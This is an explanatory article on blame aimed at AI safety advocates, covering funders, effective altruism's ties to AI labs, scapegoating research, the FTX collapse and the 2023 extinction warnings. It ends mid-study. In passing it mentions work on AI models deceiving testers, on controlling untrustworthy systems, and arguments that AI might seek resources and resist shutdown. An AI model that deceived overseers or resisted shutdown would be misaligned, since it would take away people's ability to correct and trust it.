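# Scapegoating of AI Safety Researchers and Advocates

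## Who AI safety advocates are, and when blame becomes scapegoating

AI safety is the field that aims to stop advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of the systems. Some of its researchers think AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2022, various critics have accused people who warn of this risk of being marketers for the AI industry, an elitist faction, agents of large companies that want friendly regulation, "woke" censors and inciters of violence. "Doomer", the common label for someone who thinks AI may well cause catastrophe, is mostly an insult.

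These accusations are hard to reconcile, since people promoting the industry would have little reason to sabotage it. Some are also much truer than others. Judging them takes some knowledge of who the accused are and who pays them, and a way to tell deserved blame from undeserved blame.

### The people who do the work

Much of the technical safety work happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Safety staff there test models for dangerous abilities before release and study alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what its developers intend. The companies employ few such people. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the companies' staffing and concluded that their safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

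Outside the companies, independent evaluators also test AI models. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete unaided, and Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive the people testing them. The AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Campaign groups include PauseAI, which started in 2023 and organises protests for an international halt to the training of the most powerful models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which used to focus on research, now spends much of its effort warning the public that continued AI development will probably kill everyone.

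All these people belong to the AI safety community in the broad sense, but they disagree about much. An alignment researcher at Anthropic, for example, helps build the AI systems whose development PauseAI wants to stop. Almost any claim about what "the AI safety people" did is therefore too broad, and which of them did what matters for assigning blame.

AI safety researchers and advocates do share a funder to a striking degree, so critics have grounds to say that one donor's priorities shape the field. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the field's largest source of grants. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the organisation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026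 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Individual grants have also become very large, including $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

People often confuse AI safety with two neighbouring kinds of work, AI ethics and content moderation. AI ethics deals with harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or policing, surveillance, and the mistreatment of the workers who label training data. Many of its scholars think the AI safety community draws money and attention away from these harms and towards speculative ones. Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform takes down or which subjects a chatbot declines to discuss. The three are hard to tell apart in practice,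 partly because companies call all of them "safety", and partly because a chatbot's refusal to explain nerve agents looks to the user much like its refusal to tell a crude joke. But a researcher who tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon usually has no say over how that model talks about gender or immigration.

### Effective altruism and its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), the movement grew through universities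 and online communities in the 2010s, and its main causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. AI became a more prominent cause later, especially among longtermists.

Longtermism is the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that if humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live have yet to be born, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction is enormously valuable. People can worry about AI without accepting this argument, because most victims of a catastrophe within the next ten years would be people alive now.

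The rationalist community is a third group. It formed around blogs, especially LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members study probability and common errors of judgement, hoping to reason better. Many live in the San Francisco Bay Area, and many took the danger of AI seriously long before the subject was respectable. Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily, though plenty of people belong to one group and reject the other.

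Effective altruists make an easy political target. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of them in which 70% leaned left, 68.8% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.4. Their most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, committed fraud, and in autumn 2026 the White House began attacking the movement by name.

AI safety advocates have long-standing ties to the leading AI companies. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread equally over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy argued that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, that OpenAI would then matter far more than any group working on risk alone, and that the partnership would be worth more than the research the money bought. It also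 disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The Amodeis left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Karnofsky, now Daniela Amodei's husband, works there too, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. In 2023, Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board. Anthropic has since announced his departure from the trust.

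KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Many of the company's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), so some of that money will probably go to AI safety groups, perhaps including groups whose job is to check on Anthropic. That is an ordinary conflict of interest, and it is fair to ask about it.

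Ties to effective altruism don't show that effective altruists run OpenAI or Anthropic. Scribner notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, and Transformer describes both as having distanced themselves from the movement while remaining publicly entangled with it. Three years of grants to OpenAI bought a board seat and some influence, but far less than control.

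These ties make the charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve the regulated firms instead of the public, somewhat more plausible. Licensing is the standard example. A large company can afford a licence that a start-up may not be able to, so it has a reason to welcome the rule and even to ask for it. In AI safety, the charge is that advocates help the leading laboratories shut out their rivals, perhaps without meaning to. To establish this, a critic has to show that a particular rule favours the firms and that the firms or their allies influenced it, because shared houses and marriages are not enough evidence.

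### Why people move blame

The psychology paper *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (Rothschild, Landau and colleagues, 2012) defines scapegoating as attributing "inordinate blame for a negative outcome" to a person or group, and proposes two motives for it. Blaming others can relieve the guilt of people who feel partly responsible for a harm. It can also restore a sense of control to people who cannot explain the harm, because a culprit is someone they can understand and fight.

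They tested this on environmental damage. In the first experiment, 114 people on a university campus in the American Midwest filled in one of three questionnaires. One drew attention to the respondent's own harmful habits, such as driving when they could walk. Another attributed environmental hazards to unknown sources, and the third asked harmless questions about personality. Everyone then rated how far oil companies deserved blame and punishment, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 3.94 after the personality questionnaire, 4.53 after the one about habits and 4.66 after the one about unknown sources. Guilt explained part of the increase after the habits questionnaire, and a weaker sense of control explained part of the increase after the one about unknown sources.

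The second experiment is more convincing because it manipulated those feelings directly. Sixty-one students read an invented scientific article that attributed climate change to young Americans like themselves, to middle-aged Americans or to unknown causes. They then wrote a few sentences about either something that made them feel like a decent person or something they had complete control over. Students who had read that their own age group was at fault blamed international corporations much more after writing about control (4.15) than after writing about decency (2.90). Those who had read that the causes were unknown blamed corporations less after writing about control (2.92) than after writing about decency (4.37). Each exercise reduced blame only when it addressed the threat raised by the article, whether to students' sense of decency or to their sense of control.

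The samples were small, nearly all the subjects were students, and the topic was always the same. Oil companies also really do contribute to climate change, so the experiments can't show that the blame was undeserved. They do show that blame rose and fell with the blamers' feelings while the companies' conduct stayed the same, which is reason enough to examine the people assigning blame as well as those they accuse.

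In a third experiment, Rothschild and colleagues tested what makes a good scapegoat. The psychologist Peter Glick had argued that a scapegoat has to look powerful and malicious enough to have caused the harm, whereas older theories held that people pick on the weak. The researchers gave 64 students either oil companies or the Amish to consider as contributors to climate change. Among students who had read that their own age group was responsible, guilt averaged 3.17 out of 6 with the oil companies as the target and 4.25 with the Amish, who evidently did not work as a scapegoat. Among students who had read that the cause was unknown, the oil companies raised the sense of control over their own lives from 4.11 to 4.81. They also raised those students' guilt, which the researchers had not expected. On Glick's account, the AI safety community would make a good scapegoat. It is small, but it has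 a billion-dollar funder and friends in the AI laboratories, and much of what makes it open to fair criticism also makes it a believable villain.

In *Displacing blame over the ingroup's harming of a disadvantaged group*, Rothschild, Landau and colleagues later extended the idea from personal guilt to guilt over what one's own group has done. These findings don't justify dismissing an opponent's anger. In a 2017 PsyPost interview about related work, Rothschild said that guilt predicted outrage among both liberals and conservatives, and that treating only the other side's outrage as false would be another self-serving bias. AI safety advocates who call every critic a scapegoater can be criticized for the same bias.

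Politicians have reason to shift blame regardless of guilt. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit. To avoid blame, they keep awkward questions off the agenda, pass decisions to someone else, join the popular side or find a scapegoat. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish avoiding blame in anticipation of trouble from avoiding it afterwards. The first seems especially relevant to AI, where the worst harms people argue about have not happened.

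It is less clear whether shifting blame works. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves found in experiments that the public viewed leaders who accepted responsibility for a crisis more favorably than leaders who deflected it. Scapegoating may hurt the politician who does it, so any claim that it helped needs evidence in each case.

### Telling scapegoating from criticism

From this research one can build a working test. Blame amounts to scapegoating when three conditions hold together:

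1. The blame exceeds the target's part in the harm.
2. The blamer gains by moving it, for instance in votes, money or relief from scrutiny.
3. The blame falls on a group's identity instead of on stated acts.

Any one of these conditions alone is common and often innocent. People exaggerate in anger, and a competitor who exposes a genuine fault may profit from it. The condition about identity needs the most care. Alicke (2000) argued in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* that people who first react unfavourably then review the evidence in a way that favours blame, so dislike of a group can inflate their estimate of what the group did. But beliefs are sometimes a legitimate target. If a foundation says it made a grant for longtermist reasons, critics who attack longtermism are addressing its stated reasons. Someone who says "You can't trust effective altruists" is judging people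 by the group they belong to.

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI system that dispatches ambulances. A safety group examined the system and reported that it copes with heavy demand, but never tested this. One busy night the system fails and patients wait for hours. A newspaper reports that the group claimed a test it had not done and that hospitals relied on the claim. This is fair criticism, even if it ruins the group and profits the newspaper, because it identifies what the group did and blames the group only for that.

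The company's chief executive, who had cut the trial period from six months to two weeks, tells investors that "doomers" never wanted AI in hospitals and that people of that sort caused the failure. The investors stop asking about the trial. All three conditions hold here, although the group is still guilty of something. This is typical, since a scapegoat need only be blamed for more than its share.

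The same four questions apply to each episode since 2022: what went wrong, who blamed whom for it, how much of the accusation was true, and how much harm the blame did. The third has to be answered before the blame can be called scapegoating, because judging blame excessive requires some estimate of how much was deserved. The harm has to be assessed separately, since an accusation can do a lot of damage or very little whether or not it is true.

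## The FTX collapse of November 2022

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm called Alameda Research, and told customers that the two businesses kept their money separate. In November 2022, the trade publication CoinDesk published a balance sheet which suggested that Alameda relied heavily on FTT, a token that FTX had created (Fortune, 2024). Such a token holds its value only while people trust the company behind it. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy.

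The deposits were missing because Bankman-Fried had spent them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, he moved billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda and had colleagues alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically without limit. He used the money to invest, buy property, make political donations and repay Alameda's debts. Prosecutors put the theft from customers at more than $8 billion. FTX's investors lost another $1.7 billion to the fraud, and Alameda's lenders lost $1.3 billion.

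Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried that December. A New York jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and on 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). The court ruled against him again in August.

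Bankman-Fried's stated reason for making money connects FTX to AI safety, though the fraud itself did not concern AI. He was the most famous example of "earning to give", the practice among effective altruists of taking a lucrative job to donate the proceeds. Alameda drew many of its first employees from the movement, and by 2022 Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's largest donors.

### The Future Fund

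Most of the money that reached AI safety came through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in late February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to the fund's *Announcing the Future Fund*, it was part of the FTX Foundation, which Bankman-Fried primarily financed. Nick Beckstead ran the fund, and William MacAskill, the co-founder of Giving What We Can, was on the team. They planned to give away $100 million in the first year. *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) noted that this would put the fund on a similar level to Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of effective altruist projects.

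It passed that target within four months. By late June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its staff chose some recipients themselves and picked others from an open call that drew over 1,700 applications. The fund also tried "regranting", giving more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and letting them recommend recipients. Staff screened those recommendations for conflicts of interest and possible harm, usually within 72 hours.

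| Route | All grants | Total | AI grants | Total for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73M | 1 | about $4M |
| All routes | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

(The AI figures for grants chosen by staff are what remains after subtracting the other two routes.)

AI therefore accounted for 29% of the grants but only about 15% of the money, less than either biological risks ($30 million) or effective altruism ($34 million). The true share for AI safety may be somewhat higher, since some of the money for effective altruism presumably went to recruiting people who later worked on AI. Ought, a non-profit building an AI research assistant, got $5 million, and a mathematics professor at Cornell got $1.5 million for work on alignment theory. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 for a summer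 of research, most of it on AI safety.

The whole FTX Future Fund team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that paid for their work. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. Some recipients had presumably turned down other jobs, or hired people, because they were counting on that money.

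### Demands for the money back

American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company demand the return of some payments it made before it failed, so that they can share the money among its creditors. They can do this even if the recipient did nothing wrong. FTX's grantees faced the threat of these demands, known as clawbacks, for two years.

The largest settlement among effective altruist groups came from Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several of the movement's main organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its British and American branches together repaid $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024) reported that the British branch's share was $4.3 million. Britain's Charity Commission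 investigated and concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's funds after the collapse, according to cryptonewz's *FTX-Funded Charity Effective Ventures Acted 'Diligently' Protecting Funds*.

AI safety groups handled their FTX grants in different ways. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Californian non-profit, set aside its whole $1.25 million grant without waiting for a court. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) argued that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the legal position, but acknowledged that the decision was easy for a group that had spent little of the grant and had other donors. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers, returned all its FTX money in a settlement, which it published as a guide for other grantees.

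Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that in October 2023 FTX's new managers asked a court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, over at least $6.5 million that FTX had transferred to it in 2022. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reported that, according to the filing, the center had refused to account for the payments voluntarily. If the filing was accurate, it is fair to criticize how the center dealt with the people trying to repay FTX's customers, but the refusal is not evidence that the center knew where the money had come from.

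Most small grantees never faced a lawsuit. A court filing quoted in a discussion under *habryka's quick takes* described suing many of the smaller regrant recipients as uneconomical. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, and *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* advised that anyone the estate had not sued by then should be safe, unless they had signed an agreement to extend it.

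### Anthropic shares and political donations

FTX's biggest outlay on AI was a commercial investment of about $500 million in Anthropic, some 25 times what the Future Fund had given to AI projects by June 2022. The bankruptcy estate sold the stake, roughly 8% of the company, in two rounds in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The investment is Bankman-Fried's most obvious connection to an AI company, and the proceeds helped repay the people he had stolen from, though that was luck and does not excuse the theft.

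Another large share of the money went to politics. Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried used more than $100 million of customers' money for donations before the 2022 midterm elections, and the U.S. Department of Justice notes that the recipients came from both parties. Fortune reported that Nishad Singh, a senior FTX executive who had pleaded guilty, testified about these donations at the trial. The spending most closely tied to effective altruism was on a congressional primary in Oregon, where a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) financed by Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn. Flynn, who had worked on AI policy and campaigned on preventing pandemics, lost. A critic could reasonably say that the movement was trying to buy a seat in Congress with Bankman-Fried's money, which turned out to belong to other people.

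### From Bankman-Fried to AI safety

Commentators linked the collapse to AI safety within days. Gizmodo's November 2022 article on the Future Fund team's resignation discussed Bankman-Fried, then effective altruism, then critics who worried that the movement's interest in longtermism and rogue AI distracted it from present social problems. These objections were old, and the article attributed them to others. But a reader who had never heard of AI safety would have first encountered it in a story about a failed crypto exchange.

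On 30 November the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, known for her work on bias in AI, argued in an essay for *Wired* that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous kind of "AI safety" research. The magazine's subheading named Bankman-Fried as a supporter of the philosophy behind that research. Gebru objected chiefly to rich donors' power to set a research agenda. FTX's failure strengthened that objection by showing how much of the field's money could depend on one person.

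Effective altruism was still associated with Bankman-Fried nearly four years later. On 23 September 2026, *The Nation* published *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), an attack on effective altruism and AI "doomerism". The essay appeared beneath a photograph of Bankman-Fried, with a caption calling him the movement's "fraud-addled poster boy". The Trump administration was also attacking effective altruism by then, and Futrelle mocked its claims of a conspiracy in the same essay.

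According to a lawsuit that Fortune (2023) described, Stanford University, another recipient, received about $5.5 million from FTX-related entities, largely for research on pandemics and their prevention. Stanford moved to return its gifts too, but hardly anyone concluded that pandemic research was discredited. AI safety had the disadvantage of being unfamiliar and of sharing a philosophy and several prominent people with the donor.

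### Who had been warned, and who knew

The strongest part of the case against effective altruism concerns 2018, when a large group of employees left Alameda after a dispute with Bankman-Fried. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends at the firm, described their complaints in the comments beneath the statement by Beckstead and colleagues. The complaints included reckless risks, poor safeguards on moving money, and a failure to distinguish investors' money from Alameda's own. Vaughan believed that the basic facts had circulated widely among the movement's leaders and reached some members of the Future Fund, but said he was not accusing anyone there of knowing about fraud.

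Two former employees gave conflicting replies. One called parts of Vaughan's summary inaccurate and saw "no elaborate conspiracy", just an unpleasant boss with a huge appetite for risk. The other thought Vaughan had overstated the ownership dispute but was not fundamentally wrong about it, and said Bankman-Fried believed that rules did not apply to him. This employee had clashed badly with Bankman-Fried and told readers to discount the testimony for that reason.

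*Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that Alameda's early staff had repeatedly warned leading effective altruists, including MacAskill, that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and negligent. The staff said they had not foreseen fraud on this scale. MacAskill declined to answer the magazine's detailed questions because he did not want to get ahead of an independent investigation. On the day of the bankruptcy, he had written publicly that he had trusted Bankman-Fried, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had betrayed both the customers and MacAskill.

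The law firm Mintz carried out that investigation for Effective Ventures. It interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the criminal fraud. The finding is useful but limited, because Effective Ventures commissioned the work and has not published the report, and because the finding does not establish whether anyone ignored signs of bad character. Zachary Robinson, the charity's head, conceded in its announcement that knowledge of criminal activity "isn't the only concern".

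Leaders who heard even half of the 2018 complaints should have asked harder questions before they joined Bankman-Fried's foundation and lent him their reputations. Professional investors also missed the fraud and lost $1.7 billion. That only partly excuses the leaders, since most of the investors probably had no former colleagues warning them.

A broader accusation is that the philosophy itself produced the fraud. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences, and would gamble everything for a slightly higher expected total of good, might persuade himself that borrowing customers' deposits is justified. Bankman-Fried had said things in interviews that fit this description, and several of his closest colleagues shared his commitment to effective altruism. But the second former employee thought, with very little confidence, that Bankman-Fried's flaws had nothing to do with the movement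 and that he had always seemed more interested in power than in doing good. Nobody can settle this from one case. Even if the accusation is right, it applies to a way of reasoning about ends and means, which a person can reject while still thinking that AI is dangerous.

Nothing on the public record suggests that AI safety grantees knew about the fraud. The best evidence is the trial testimony of three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues, who had pleaded guilty and appeared for the prosecution. Jason Halperin, the former federal prosecutor who led the Mintz inquiry, wrote in reply to the Effective Ventures announcement that all three had testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. They had strong reason to name anyone else who did. A student with a $10,000 summer grant is also unlikely to have understood FTX's accounts better than its investors did.

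Few commentators in 2022 quite blamed AI safety researchers for the fraud, which would have been badly excessive. Most used the scandal to draw attention to beliefs and funding arrangements they already disliked. This was often guilt by association, but it was not scapegoating in the full sense, because most critics were not shifting blame away from themselves or anyone else, and Bankman-Fried still got nearly all of it.

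### The damage and the recovery

The clearest loss was money. A fund that had given away $132 million in four months disappeared in a week. In June it had described about $25 million in further grants as likely, and any of these it had not yet paid were lost too. It had also set aside more than $100 million for regranting, of which $31 million had gone out by June. Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022) warned on 11 November that the collapse threatened philosophy projects on AI as well as on effective altruism. The fraud caused these losses, and they would have followed even if no journalist had ever mentioned AI safety, so they cannot be counted as harm caused by blame.

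Damage to reputation is harder to measure. Surveys by the research group Rethink Priorities found that only a few per cent of American adults knew what effective altruism was, so most of the public had no opinion of it to change. But when Rethink Priorities surveyed the movement's own members after the collapse, their satisfaction with the community had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, and over 30% said they had lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures. The members most disgusted by the scandal may have left without answering, in which case the true fall was larger.

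The movement also reorganised. Alongside its settlement, Effective Ventures announced that it would turn its projects into independent organisations over one to two years, saying that the events of the previous year had shown the drawbacks of keeping them together. It had already tightened its checks on donors.

Funding for AI safety has since grown far beyond what FTX provided. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed more than 17 times the Future Fund's AI total up to June 2022. The field still depends heavily on a single funder.

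Effective altruism itself took longer to recover. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the movement had grown steadily until 2022, when the collapse of FTX badly damaged it. Robinson, who now leads the Centre for Effective Altruism and has an obvious interest in reporting a recovery, said in November 2026 that after several difficult years "we're on an up right now", and pointed to attendance at the movement's New York conference the month before. He also said that global health and development still get much more of the movement's money than AI does.

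## The 2023 extinction warnings and the charge that they are industry marketing

Four months after FTX collapsed, AI safety advocates reached a far larger audience with an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. A second, much shorter statement followed in May 2023. Critics replied that talk of extinction is advertising for the companies that build AI, a charge people still make. They were responding to two problems they saw, rather than to a single disaster: investors and journalists were overrating AI, and governments were neglecting the people it already harmed. They partly blamed the warnings for both.

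### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The letter mentions the risk of losing "control of our civilization", but also propaganda and the loss of jobs. Its policy proposals include watermarks for synthetic content and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

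The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the institute, according to Fortune (2023). Its largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Elon Musk signed the letter. Before the institute began checking signatures, pranksters added other names, including Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The letter now has 31,810 signatures.

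Many people signed the letter without agreeing with all of it. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories and heard from 37. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and no large majority expected the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents mostly wanted to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. This was a course paper with a small, self-selected sample, but it is one of the few attempts to ask signatories why they signed.

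The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the second statement on 30 May. The statement is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei), as well as other executives from Microsoft and Google. No leader from Meta signed. Many other signatories were academics, including the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

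### The critics' case

The pause letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of language models. The "parrots" are systems that choose each next word from patterns in their training data without understanding the context. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written the paper, did not welcome the citation. They replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru had founded.

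DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* contains an early version of each part of the case. It argues that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and described it as if it had a mind, which encourages people to trust systems such as ChatGPT uncritically and to hold the machine responsible for harm instead of the company that built it. It also says it is dangerous to "distract ourselves" with an imagined utopia or apocalypse, and asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Gebru and her colleagues described the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation that looked forward to enhanced "posthumans" colonising space. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't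 have".

A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 argued that doomsday talk drives countries to race each other, which encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres turned the third complaint into a theory. They coined the term TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out the seven ideologies behind the acronym:

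- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human bodies and minds
- extropianism, an especially optimistic form of transhumanism from the 1990s
- singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman AI will abruptly transform the world
- cosmism, which hopes that humans or their digital successors will spread through space
- rationalism, in the sense of the community around LessWrong
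- effective altruism
- longtermism

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a 2024 paper in which Gebru and Torres asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can. They traced the ambition to these overlapping movements, which they said grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argued that people who promise an AI paradise and people who fear an AI apocalypse share one ideology, and that both groups use the language of safety to escape accountability. They also argued that engineers should build systems for defined tasks, because they cannot properly test one that is supposed to do everything.

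### Whether the warnings are marketing

Concern about the dangers of advanced AI predates DeepMind (founded in 2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021), which rules out the crudest version of the charge, that AI companies invented the danger. The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine that could improve itself might quickly surpass human intelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) also cites work from 2008 on why AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist shutdown. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, before OpenAI and Anthropic were founded.

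The early warnings predate OpenAI and Anthropic, but they also helped lead to the founding of both companies, which is awkward for safety advocates. Musk co-founded OpenAI partly because he didn't trust Google to develop AI safely, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with a similar idea.

It is also unclear whether the warnings raised much money. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have both excited investors and alarmed other people. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the answer, but readers don't need to trust him to see that the funding and the warnings could have a common cause.

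Investors may dislike a warning if they think somebody will act on it. According to Futrelle, Amodei's remarks about the need to "pace" AI development sent chip stocks plunging in September 2026. This is some evidence against the marketing charge, though it was only one bad day for chip makers, and a vague warning about immense power might still help a company raise money.

The signatories' interests varied. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei ran companies that stood to gain if people believed AI was powerful. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the pause letter, so he had a reason to want OpenAI to stop for six months. Tallinn had led Anthropic's first large funding round. The professors of climate science had nothing comparable to gain, and Hinton had just left Google to speak more freely. Safety researchers do benefit when donors take their subject seriously, as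 the size of Coefficient Giving's grants shows. That is a reason to check their arguments, but the same is true of researchers in every field, including those who study present harms.

AI companies also disagreed about the warnings. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, dismissed much of the talk about AI's future powers as speculative and said that current problems deserved full attention. Meta was competing with OpenAI for customers and staff, so if warnings of extinction were simply good for business, its leaders had reason to issue them too. But arguing that such warnings distract from current problems could also serve Meta's interests, since it had little reason to want new rules for advanced models.

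The company heads' behaviour is more suspicious. All three signed the May statement, which committed them to nothing, but none signed the pause letter, which would have delayed their work by six months. They may have had other reasons, such as doubting that competitors would stop. But a critic can fairly say that they were willing to warn of the danger but not to slow their work because of it.

The warnings could work as marketing even if the company heads believe them. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the more careful claim that a warning can double as a sales pitch. A surgeon who sincerely tells patients that an operation is difficult also advertises her own skill. Amodei was advising Open Philanthropy on AI years before he had a company to promote, which is some evidence that he means what he says, but the warnings may still help Anthropic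 sell Claude. A more useful test is whether company heads support measures that would hurt their own business. Even that test can mislead, because an expensive rule may hurt smaller competitors more, which is the basis for the charge of regulatory capture.

The marketing charge has some merit against three or four chief executives, but critics go too far when they extend it to everyone who signed alongside them.

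### Whether they distract from present harms

If the distraction charge is right, people who hear about extinction should care less about bias or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the experiments in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and in June with 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender and registered their hypotheses in advance.

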